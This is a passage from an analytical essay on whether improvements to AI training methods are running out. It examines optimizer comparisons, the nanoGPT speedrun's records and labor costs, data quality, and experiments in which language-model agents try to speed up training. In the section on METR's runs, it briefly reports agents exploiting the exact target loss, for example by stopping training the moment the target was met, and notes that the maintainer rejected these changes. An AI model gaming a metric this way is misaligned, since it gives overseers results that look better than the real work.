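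Someone who believes in fishing out can add that SOAP, Kron and Muon follow quite different rules yet give about the same speed-up on models of up to 520 million parameters, which may mean that all three are running into the same limit. Muon's core step, orthogonalization, also seems to have little room left for improvement. Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes Polar Express, an improved method for this step. Robert Gower, one of its creators, says that to do better "you are going to have to reframe the question". His remark suggests that the current approach is nearly exhausted, but it leaves open what a new question would bring.

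The last row of the table is the weakest part of this case. Wen and colleagues extrapolated it from 16 runs on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. *Beyond AdamW*, a later study by NVIDIA researchers, tested much larger models. According to a summary of the study, SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on multi-billion-parameter models trained on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), and they held up at batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. A direct test on large models should count for more than an extrapolation, so the forecast that Muon's advantage vanishes is probably wrong, at least for training runs of this kind.

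Results depend heavily on the setting. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) found no consistent advantage for Muon over Adam in controlled experiments. A large comparison by Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked AdEMAMix and MARS, two refinements of Adam, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly at 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch, where gradients are noisy and extra averaging helps. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

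This also raises a doubt about the proxy tasks. The language proxy in Lion's search used batches of only 2,048 tokens, so even if matrix multiplication had been among the allowed operations, the search might have tried something like Muon and discarded it. The doubt isn't decisive, because Lion also works best with large batches and the search still found it.

The 2017 search offers a clearer example of a test that hid a good idea. The controller also proposed versions of AddSign that used Adam's update in place of the gradient, but Bello and colleagues set them aside because they did not perform as well on their image tasks. Years later, people developed Cautious AdamW, an optimizer that follows nearly the same rule. It skips any weight for which Adam's update and the current gradient have opposite signs. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, it beat AdamW by a small margin on language models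 in all but the smallest experiment.

NAdamW, an AdamW variant based on work from 2016, also counts against the view that only exotic ideas remained. It blends the current gradient into the momentum before dividing, which takes one extra statement in Lion's search space. At 1.2 billion parameters, it gave about the same 1.1-times speed-up as Muon. On Chen and colleagues' vision test, however, plain NAdam scored 78.91% and AdamW scored 78.89%, so a search that relied on such tasks had little basis for keeping the change.

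The comparisons support a modest version of fishing out. Ten years of work on optimizers, by people and programs, produced gains of 10% to 40% over a well-tuned AdamW, so a forecaster should not expect much from another optimizer of a familiar kind. But the fastest optimizers belong to a family that Google's two program searches could not have found, and an estimate of undiscovered optimizers based on what those searches found would have left that family out.

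We don't know whether another such family exists. In a June post on X, Rohan Anil (2026) recalled being told in 2024 that something better than the Shampoo family was possible, and wrote that this is "very true" and that such an optimizer now exists. Anil helped develop Shampoo for large-scale training and is well placed to judge, but other researchers can't test the claim without a published method.

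### Optimizers that an agent rewrites during training

The update rules of AdamW, Lion and Muon are fixed before training begins, and any adjustment during the run follows instructions written in advance. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. In their system, OPAL, a language-model agent (Claude Opus 5.5) watches a single training run and rewrites the optimizer's source code as it goes. It can write a separate rule for each group of weights or respond when the loss suddenly jumps. The agent gets no practice runs and keeps nothing from one run to the next.

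Neither Google search could represent this, because each scored a rule by training with it from start to finish. A rule could not include a decision that someone first thought of at step 2,000.

Bai and colleagues chose tasks for which no one had tuned a recipe. They trained the speedrun's small GPT model on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and on the usual English text with the batch size cut to a quarter. In each case OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes adapted from the speedrun's optimization leaderboard. It also improved an image generator's official recipe, lowering FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 2.18 to 1.83.

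A test on Amharic text helps to separate new ideas from ordinary tuning. The score is in bits per sentence, and lower is better:

| Recipe | Fixed throughout | With OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Official settings | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Learning rate tuned over several runs | 80.89 | 80.73 |

Starting from the official settings, the agent gained 2.37 bits in one run, a little less than the 2.59 gained by tuning the learning rate. That is useful to anyone who can do only one run. But most of the agent's gain seems to be the same improvement that tuning provides, because the agent added only 0.16 bits once the learning rate was tuned. The 0.16 figure is the better estimate of what rewriting the optimizer mid-run adds to a tuned recipe, though it comes from a small model and a single language.

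## What human researchers found over the same years

An automated search may find little because the program is weak. Whatever people found over the same years was there to find, so their gains set a minimum for the stock of undiscovered algorithms, however weak the automated searchers were. The nanoGPT speedrun is an unusually well-documented case because contestants publish the code behind every record.

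### The speedrun's rules

Contestants must train a language model on eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The target comes from Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes and counts as the first record.

*Modded nanogpt* has few rules. Contestants may not change the training or test text, and they must repeat the run often enough to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. They also may not use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of untimed preparation. They may change anything else, including the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the low-level code that runs on the processors, so the search space is much wider than the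 fixed cells of architecture search.

### Where the 31-fold speed-up came from

In April 2026 METR used Claude Code, a coding agent, to help classify all 77 records by where each one's idea came from. An imported idea comes straight from a paper or a software library, an adapted one changes existing work significantly, and an invented one originated in the speedrun.

Each record shortens the training time left by earlier ones, so the speed-ups multiply. Imported ideas together made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. The product is about 32, which matches the 31-fold total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the progress and invented ideas for about 14%.

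The classification by depth is just as lopsided. Shallow ideas and moderate ones, which take some expertise to adapt, account for a factor of roughly 21. The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from deep ideas and breakthroughs, including a factor of 1.26 from Muon alone.

The first 20 records took eight months and cut the time by a factor of 15, to three minutes. Muon was the only invention among them. Contestants were mostly catching up with published research by adding techniques that larger models already used. The next 57 records took 14 months and cut the time by a further factor of 2.1. A third of those were inventions, but small ones. Without Muon, the combined speedup from inventions falls from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.27, or a little over 1% for each of the remaining 19 or so.

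The results are more favorable to the fishing-out view than the 31-fold speed-up suggests, because the imported ideas had already been discovered and were just not used in this program. Undiscovered ideas account for a speed-up of between 1.6-fold and 4.8-fold, depending on how much of the adapted work counts as new. Even some of the inventions may be rediscoveries of methods that AI companies use but don't publish.

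### The price of a 1% gain

In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% gain since January 2025 had taken about 16 hours of human labor, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, with no clear rise over time.

The estimate has two sources. One is a pair of interviews with leading contributors, who recalled the hours behind six of their records:

| Record | Speed-up | Hours | Hours per 1% | How the contributor spent the time |
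|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 | Mostly studying the model's behavior for clues |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 | Tuning a method taken from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 | Tuning a one-line change from a paper |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 | Reading about batch size, then experiments |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 | Reworking an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas over three days |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 | |

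The other source is Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that read the code and discussion for each record and estimated the effort. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. They were too low for the six records in the table, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives the 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which gives a range of 11 to 26 hours. The model's estimates for single records were poor. It estimated about 7 hours for record 46, but the contributor remembered 40.

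Both sources probably miss a lot of work. One contributor reported about 500 more hours spent thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, and METR left those hours out. Spread over that person's 18 records, they come to about 28 hours each, more than the average in the table.

METR estimates that people spent a total of about 1,650 hours on the speedrun up to April 2026, which is less than one person's working year. Even double that would be a small amount. The speedrun therefore shows what a modest amount of skilled labor found, but we can't tell from it when a large amount would stop finding improvements.

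### Do steady returns count against fishing out?

METR uses a standard model from growth economics, in which the percentage gain from an hour of work is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the training speed already reached and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a 1% gain takes twice as many hours of work each time the speed doubles. As training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the speed doubled but the hours needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same, which puts β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

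The price had already jumped once, at about record 19. Before then, each 1% cost only around $200. METR also finds that an invented gain takes roughly eight times as much effort as an imported one of the same size. Contestants used up a backlog of cheap known techniques and then turned to inventing new ones, which was slower, so it was the imported techniques that were fished out.

The later steadiness is only weak evidence that the slower source isn't running out too. The hours per 1% in the interviews range from 4 to 53, so a doubling could easily go unnoticed. Both contributors also felt that the remaining ideas had become harder to find but that their better tools and intuition had roughly made up for it, which would keep the pace steady even as the ideas ran out.

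New research also kept arriving from outside the speedrun. METR describes most of the recent records as original, but that is hard to reconcile with its own earlier count, in which only a third were inventions. Three of the six records in the table clearly drew on published work, and METR's figure of 16 hours excludes the labor behind those papers. Some of the outside research also grew out of the speedrun. For example, contestants adopted Polar Express in 2025, and nobody could have looked for this refinement of Muon before Muon existed, which is the effect Jones describes.

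All this makes it hard to identify a trend in either direction. After a 15-fold gain in eight months, the record hovered near three minutes from January to July 2025, as we would expect if few improvements were left to find. It then fell by another 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the 16 changes responsible. Its writer, who came up with most of them, had a job outside AI and had been studying language models for about six months. A commenter on the post said they had thought the contest was saturated.

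### The attempts nobody recorded

The list of records contains only successes. To know whether good ideas are getting rarer, we would need to know how many attempts each record took, and few contestants publish that number.

djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, is a useful exception. Three students at Yale tried a couple of dozen changes to gain 0.6 seconds on a record of about 82. Roughly a third of their ideas failed on the first run. The one that worked began as a published method that removes from each attention layer's output the part that repeats what the current token already carries. In its published form it narrowly missed the target loss in every run. The students then let the model learn how much to remove in each part of each layer, which added only 36 adjustable numbers, and that saved 30 of 1,440 training steps. A searcher that tested only the textbook version would have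 filed the idea under failures.

Several of the other failures may also have been good ideas tested in the wrong setting. One was AdEMAMix, a refinement of Adam that Semenov and colleagues ranked above Muon. It keeps a very slow average of past gradients that takes tens of thousands of steps to help, and the whole speedrun lasts fewer than 1,500. The students also point out that replacing a component is harder than adding one, because the replacement has to outperform something experts have tuned for months.

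This account and the interviews suggest that skilled people get one record from every 20 or 30 ideas they test. Primer's search tested about 25,000 programs and found two changes that mattered. The comparison overstates people's advantage because they discard many ideas in their heads before testing any, but that ability is a large part of what the evolutionary searches lacked.

METR's count of labor leaves out contestants who gave up without ever setting a record. METR is somewhat reassured that the top ten of 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up, which suggests there isn't a large pool of uncounted labor. But this is weak evidence, because a list of people who succeeded doesn't show how many others tried. If more newcomers have been failing recently, a 1% gain now takes more labor than it used to, and METR's method would not detect the increase.

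### A sixfold gain from one idea

By May 2026 the speedrun seemed to have few easy improvements left. The Yale students called the current code "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed", but said this held only for directions already explored in the recipe. METR had found no single record since January 2025 that gave an improvement of more than 8%.

In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Its method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. The sixfold speedup was a larger gain than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, it should have taken about 2,800 hours, considerably more than everyone had spent on the contest up to April.

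This is the most informative event in the speedrun about what remains undiscovered. A forecaster who looked at the previous 60 or so records would have seen many small gains of similar size and no hint of anything like this. The gains were small because of where people had been looking. N-grams and retrieval are both existing techniques, and METR's scheme might well class the idea as adapted, but it was available the whole time and nobody had made it work in the speedrun.

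A lookup of short word sequences may help most in a tiny model that trains for seconds and has no time to learn them, and the speedrun can't show how much it would help a model a thousand times larger. Finding one such idea also doesn't mean there is another. But the total improvement since May 2024 is now about 400-fold, so any estimate of the undiscovered improvements at this scale was far too low if it was based on the 2025 records.

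### Ideas whose value grows with scale

Some speedrun ideas do help larger models. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched Karpathy's larger GPT-2 reproduction on a benchmark of everyday reasoning for $233 instead of $576. A note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces puts the cost of training a model to the level of the original GPT-2 at about $73, compared with some $43,000 in 2019, and credits many of the latest savings to the speedrun. (Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that drop.)

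But the speedrun doesn't seem to have produced an idea whose advantage grows strongly with scale. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post from the research group behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such ideas among the records and found no clear case. If anything, the gains were slightly larger in smaller models.

That matters because ideas of this kind may account for most of the progress in the wider field. In scaling experiments, the loss of a model, measured above the lowest loss any model could reach, typically falls as a power of the computation C. Suppose the old method's loss falls as a·C^(−α) and the new method's as b·C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain:

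f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the gain is constant, and a small test measures it as well as a large one. If β is larger, the gain grows with computation. With α = 0.075 and β = 0.1, it grows as the fourth root. An idea that is half as efficient as the old method in a small test would then break even at 16 times the computation and be five times as efficient at 10,000 times. Lion's developers were targeting tasks more than 10,000 times larger than their proxy tasks, so a search like theirs could reject a fivefold improvement because it did worse than the old method in the small test.

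Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference in exponent between the LSTM and the Transformer, and almost none between an early Transformer and a modern one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, their results put the total gain since 2012 at about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
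| Everything else they could account for | 2.6 times |

At the small scale of their experiments, by contrast, they could account for less than 100-fold, even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they did not test.

The exact multipliers deserve little trust. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, finds the argument plausible but describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". It was discussing an earlier version of the paper, where the total was more than 20,000 at a somewhat larger budget.

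A search that could express the Transformer could have found it using a small proxy task, but would have underestimated its value by a factor of more than 40. The Chinchilla rule is still the better example of an idea that a small test would miss.

There may be others that nobody knows about. People also try their ideas on small models first, so the historical record shows only the large improvements that looked good enough early on for somebody to pay for a bigger run. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason at length before answering would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, although it became very important later. If somebody had tested an idea like that on a small model and dropped it, it would have left as little trace as a failed speedrun entry.

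### Better data

The gains that researchers credit to algorithms may also come largely from better training text. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Its best guess is that training becomes about ten times more efficient each year, which implies a roughly million-fold gain between the two models. The differences in their architectures look far too small to explain that.

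In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the oldest text to the newest was worth a factor of 12.0 in computation, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest.

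The two gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. Their product is 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap among architectural changes.

The models were small, and Patel and Han give good reasons why the balance might shift at larger scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on junk text, so careful filtering helps it more. Much of the work on recipes also went into keeping very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* gives less credit to data quality, estimating a two- to fourfold gain from better text over a similar period when the amount of text is held fixed. It attributes much of the rest to using the data better, for instance by training on more text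 once instead of repeating a small collection many times.

The fishing-out problem also applies to data. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same web crawl, and they expect only limited gains from filtering a fixed supply.

Even by the skeptical estimate, though, better data helped more than nearly any single change to the Transformer since 2017, and most of the search spaces didn't include it. Neither the search that produced Primer nor the one that produced Lion changed the training text. Speedrun contestants aren't allowed to change it either. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached 2.77 with a better tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The run didn't count as a record because it changed the data.

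## Language-model agents on small training problems

In 2026, several groups swapped one language model for another in automated searches on training problems small enough to test an idea in minutes. Because the swap changes only the searcher, these experiments come close to the test proposed earlier, in which a stronger searcher works on a problem where a weaker one has stalled.

### Seven hundred experiments in two days

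The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch edits about 630 lines of Python that train a model of roughly 50 million parameters for five minutes. The agent tries to lower the model's bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text.

Kahn reports that in March 2026 the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The benefit therefore extended beyond the proxy task, although the larger model was still fairly small.

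About one experiment in 35 led to a change worth keeping, which is not far below the one record per 20 or 30 ideas that speedrun contestants seem to manage. But the 20 changes added up to 11%, or only about half a percent each, while most of the records that contestants described to METR were worth 1% to 3%.

Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same program on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments overnight. Without knowing how well tuned Shopify's code already was, nobody can tell whether the agent did better there or just had more improvements left to find.

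### Agents against classical tuners

Ferreira and colleagues ran nine search methods on Karpathy's code. They extracted the 14 settings that the code defines as constants, such as the model's depth, the batch size and four learning rates, and chose a range for each. They gave every method 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated each search three times.

Eight of the methods could only pick values for the 14 settings. Four of these were classical, including random sampling, TPE and CMA-ES. TPE estimates which values are more common among good results than bad ones and proposes similar values. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the best results. The ninth method was Karpathy's agent, which could rewrite any part of the training code.

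The starting code scored about 0.991 bits per byte. These are the average results for the most informative methods:

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
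| Random sampling | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

When confined to the 14 settings (last row), the agent improved the score by less than 0.001, while TPE improved it by about 0.014 in the same space and with the same test. A researcher who had run only the agent, the weaker searcher, could have been misled into concluding that Karpathy had already set the constants almost perfectly.

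The agent did badly because it hardly explored. Its consecutive trials were, on average, about a seventh as far apart as TPE's. Even random sampling did better, although 56% of the random trials ran out of memory and produced no score.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents fall short of the best classical methods even when they can edit the code. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6. Its average was 0.0002 behind TPE's, but repeated runs of each method varied by ten times that much, so with only three runs each, the two are effectively tied. The classical methods' fourfold speed advantage was measured against the much weaker Qwen model.

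The tie is still a disappointing result for the agent, because its search space included every combination of the 14 settings and a vast number of other programs. There may have been few code changes that helped a five-minute training run, or the agent may have missed them. The agents also had no tools and could not look anything up, and the researchers switched off Qwen's ability to reason at length before answering.

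In Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of the trials a language model sees the current state of CMA-ES and may replace its proposal. In one successful trial, the language model changed a batch size of 133,143 to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware, and switched every layer to short-range attention, which saves memory. Neither fact is built into CMA-ES, which could learn them only from trial scores.

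Combining the two searchers gave the best average in the study, so neither alone had found all the improvement available from the 14 settings. The language model's knowledge may not explain the gain, because a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which found almost nothing when it searched alone, did about as well in Centaur as one with 27 billion. Some of the benefit may have come from moving CMA-ES away from settings where it had stalled.

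### Nine new goals for the same code

Classical tuning looked much worse when the goal changed. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept Karpathy's program but stopped asking for the lowest possible loss. A candidate only had to score below 1.05 bits per byte, a threshold slightly looser than the starting code's result, while using as little as possible of one resource. They set nine such goals, with limits on other resources so that a search could not simply trade one for another.

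Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes' training. The researchers tested six agent systems, which differ in how they organize the search, with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They also ran TPE, which could again only adjust preset settings. These are some of the results with Opus 5:

| Resource to reduce | Starting code | TPE | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2 million |
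| Training time to reach the target | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Training text | 399 million tokens | 388 million | 152 million |
| Peak memory in training | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.37 GiB |

TPE came last overall, but its search space did not contain the best answers, so this result is not evidence that it searches badly. For example, agents saved parameters by storing a single layer and applying it eight times, with separately learned strengths at each depth. No combination of TPE's preset settings produces that program.

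The large gains don't mean the agents made deep discoveries. Chen and colleagues list 32 findings and note that many resemble active lines of research, including the reuse of a single layer. Karpathy's program was designed to reach a low loss quickly, and other properties, such as its memory use, had evidently received little attention. Fishing out is specific to a goal, so a program with little left to gain on one measure can still improve greatly on another.

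The way an agent organizes its work also affects how much it finds. With GPT-6 Astra, a simple procedure that tries one change at a time got the model down to 15.3 million parameters. Heuresis, a more elaborate system that keeps a diverse archive of programs, stopped at 33.0 million with the same language model. Anyone who had used only Heuresis would have overestimated the size of the smallest workable model by more than a factor of two. The simple procedure came second overall with both language models, so more elaborate systems often didn't help.

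To check whether gains from ten-minute runs would last, the researchers also retrained six of the winning programs for an hour. After half an hour, the best of them had matched the starting code's quality with 43% less training text. But by the end of the hour, all six were worse than the starting code. The search had tuned learning rates for ten minutes of training, and in at least two of the programs the learning rates had fallen to zero or close to it before the half-hour mark.

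The ideas transferred better than the complete programs: an agent that could pick from the list of findings and test them in one-hour runs reached 0.9112 bits per byte at the original model size, compared with 0.9295 for the starting code. Part of this gain may come from ordinary tuning for longer runs. Still, a proxy task can reward both a useful idea and a useless schedule in the same program, so researchers have to separate them before judging what the search found.

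### Six models on a heavily tuned program

Unlike Karpathy's program, the nanoGPT speedrun had been through two years of public competition. In July 2026 METR described runs in which six models started from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had up to five days, 32 H100 processors and a $10,000 budget to cover its own running costs and its experiments.

Training times and losses vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best score will report progress even if it has found nothing. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5's final program was about 1% faster than the starting point and Claude Opus 4.8's was about 1.5% faster, roughly the improvement from one or two human records.

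The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two stronger models' changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to accept. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the processors, which saved about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found this change by examining the timing of each training step. Most of the gain from Opus 4.8 came from a shorter training schedule that spent a larger share of its steps on long passages of text.

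Other changes exploited the exact target loss. One stopped training at the first check that met the target, and another froze part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. The maintainer rejected both as brittle and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few settings.

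Record 78 could still be improved a great deal, although in METR's runs two models found nothing and the other four found very little. By October, Brunborg's n-gram method had cut the speedrun record to 6.7 seconds, nearly 13 times faster than record 78. Nothing in METR's runs had suggested that so large an improvement was possible. Smaller gains were possible too. In June, according to Wang (2026), an automated system from the AI company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3%.

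### The expenditure horizon

METR used these runs to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human labor becomes more cost-effective. It is the crossing point from the apple-picking model, expressed in dollars.

Let g(x) be the agent's percentage gain after x dollars. METR assumes that people need $2,500 for each 1%, so the horizon H is the amount at which:

g(H) = H / 2,500

The horizon H was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which means its gain at that point was 1.3%, and about $2,300 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their gains were not real. All six estimates are therefore at most about $3,300, which is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labor that METR thinks had gone into the speedrun by April.

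The estimates depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes the horizon for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The largest figure also exceeds the budget for a single run, so it must be partly extrapolated. METR acknowledges the sensitivity and argues that the comparison between models is more robust than the dollar amounts. That is broadly right, although the ranking of the two models is reversed in the first row.

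Several features of the setup probably made the agents look worse than they were. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks the agents wasted many experiments because they always had processors available. But METR expects cheaper experiments to make little difference to how much an agent finds in total. Record 78 also included some work by agents, so some improvements the new agents could have found may already have been made.

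GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 soon leveled off, as a searcher with limited reach would. The newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. Their returns were diminishing, but they had not clearly plateaued, so $10,000 was too little to measure their reach.

METR had first tried starting from record 12, a much older and slower program. It did not count those runs as evidence because the models seemed to know the improvements that followed. Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and began with the technique behind record 14. When METR asked the models about records after 78, none showed any knowledge of them, so the 1% to 1.5% gains from that starting point, though modest, are probably real discoveries.

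### Eighteen models on one problem

The widest comparison, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), describes 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track. This separate contest counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster code doesn't help. Agents may change the optimizer, its schedules, the network's starting weights and some hyperparameters, but not the architecture or the data.

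Each run used a machine with eight H200 processors. The agents received the training script and a set of rules, and they knew that a better method existed. They had no internet access. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported a trial in which agents with internet access beat the human record at the time by 60 steps.

To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. This threshold is slightly stricter than the contest's target of 3.28, so a recipe that only just met the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. The starting recipe passed this test at 3,290 steps. The best human result was a claimed 2,600 steps, which the contest had not yet accepted. The gap between the two was 690 steps, and a model that reached s steps had closed (3,290 − s)/690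 of it.

These are selected results from the table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with the share of the gap at 24 hours worked out from the same formula:

| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Gap closed | Final steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
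| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 7% | 3,232 | 8.4% | 3.7 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 had the top score, which some news reports mistakenly credit to Opus 5.

The final scores exaggerate the differences because the runs were not equally long. Fable ran for almost nine days and GPT-5.5 for just over one. At 24 hours, Fable had removed 280 steps and GPT-5.5 had removed 56, a ratio of five to one, compared with ten to one in the final scores.

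Chance also affected the results, with two runs of the same model typically ending up about 54 steps apart at 24 hours. The 35-step gap between Fable and Opus 5 at that stage is therefore too small to show which is better, but the 224-step gap between Fable and GPT-5.5 is hard to explain by chance. Prime Intellect also compared the models after equal numbers of experiments and found nearly the same order, so the leaders' advantage did not come only from running more experiments.

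### The same ideas, handled better

The models mostly thought of the same ideas. According to Prime Intellect, the stronger models differed from the weaker ones in how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of ideas after one bad result, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea they were testing. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of scaling bugs in its own code.

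Even a strong model can probably make this mistake. Kimi K3 tried SOAP, one of the optimizers that had roughly matched Muon in the comparison by Wen and colleagues. Its first implementation of SOAP ended with a loss of 4.79. Kimi K3 built a small simulation, found and fixed a bug, and got the loss down to 3.57. Muon's was about 3.31, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP. The remaining gap is so large that bad settings or another bug are more likely explanations than a weakness in SOAP itself.

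Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and went back to ideas they had rejected. A change that does nothing in one training recipe may help once other parts of the recipe have changed. Opus 5, for example, set a new best score by retuning a setting it had already tried. Late in its run, when single changes no longer helped, Fable began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helpful together. Evolutionary searches like the one behind Primer rarely find such pairs.

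In the better runs, the agents also got more information from the same test. The rules gave them a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent made its own measurement. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that repeating a recipe with the same random seed still changes the loss, but by much less than switching to a new seed. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect a smaller difference with the same compute.

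This makes it harder to tell whether a search missed a gain because the searcher was weak or because the proxy task couldn't detect it. All 18 models had the same proxy task, but only those that used it well could detect some of the improvements. When a search discards good ideas as noise, an agent that is better at running experiments may help more than a larger test model.

### A stall that looks like exhaustion

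Muse Spark 1.1 is the clearest example of a stall. It ran 489 experiments over 3.7 days but removed only eight more steps after the first day. Fable removed 564 steps from the same recipe under the same rules. Someone who had seen only Muse Spark's run would reasonably have concluded that about 60 steps could be removed and that the agent had found nearly all of them.

Fable's result alone shows that Muse Spark had found at most about a tenth of the available improvement. If the human claim of 2,600 steps holds up, the share was at most 8.4%. Every percentage in the table is also an upper limit, because fewer than 2,600 steps may be possible.

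GPT-5.5 is a weaker example because its run was short. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. Opus 4.8 more than doubled its gain after the first day, and GPT-5.5 might have done the same if it had run for nine days.

GPT-5.5 was one of the two best models in METR's runs, published a month earlier, but it finished near the bottom here. An estimate of the remaining improvements based on what the best current agent can find may be out of date within months.

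Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology in which agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. The human record shows that the agents missed improvements that existed. Without such a record, a similar result could easily be misread as a sign that the ideas had run out.

### No new method

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The winning recipes combined better-scaled updates, limits on the size of weights, learning rates that stay high for longer, and averaging of the weights near the end of training. All resemble published techniques. The rules allowed agents to invent an optimizer as different from Muon as Muon was from AdamW, but none did, and none of them matched the claimed human result of 2,600 steps.

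The runs therefore show that many shallow improvements remained after weaker models had stalled, but they provide little evidence about deep ones. The result is consistent with the fishing-out view that few large ideas are left. Since the models kept arriving at the same ideas, 18 of them may amount to little more than one searcher with varying skill. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and could not tell whether it was a real limit of the models or a result of the contest. In a few trial runs, removing internet access made the models only slightly more creative.

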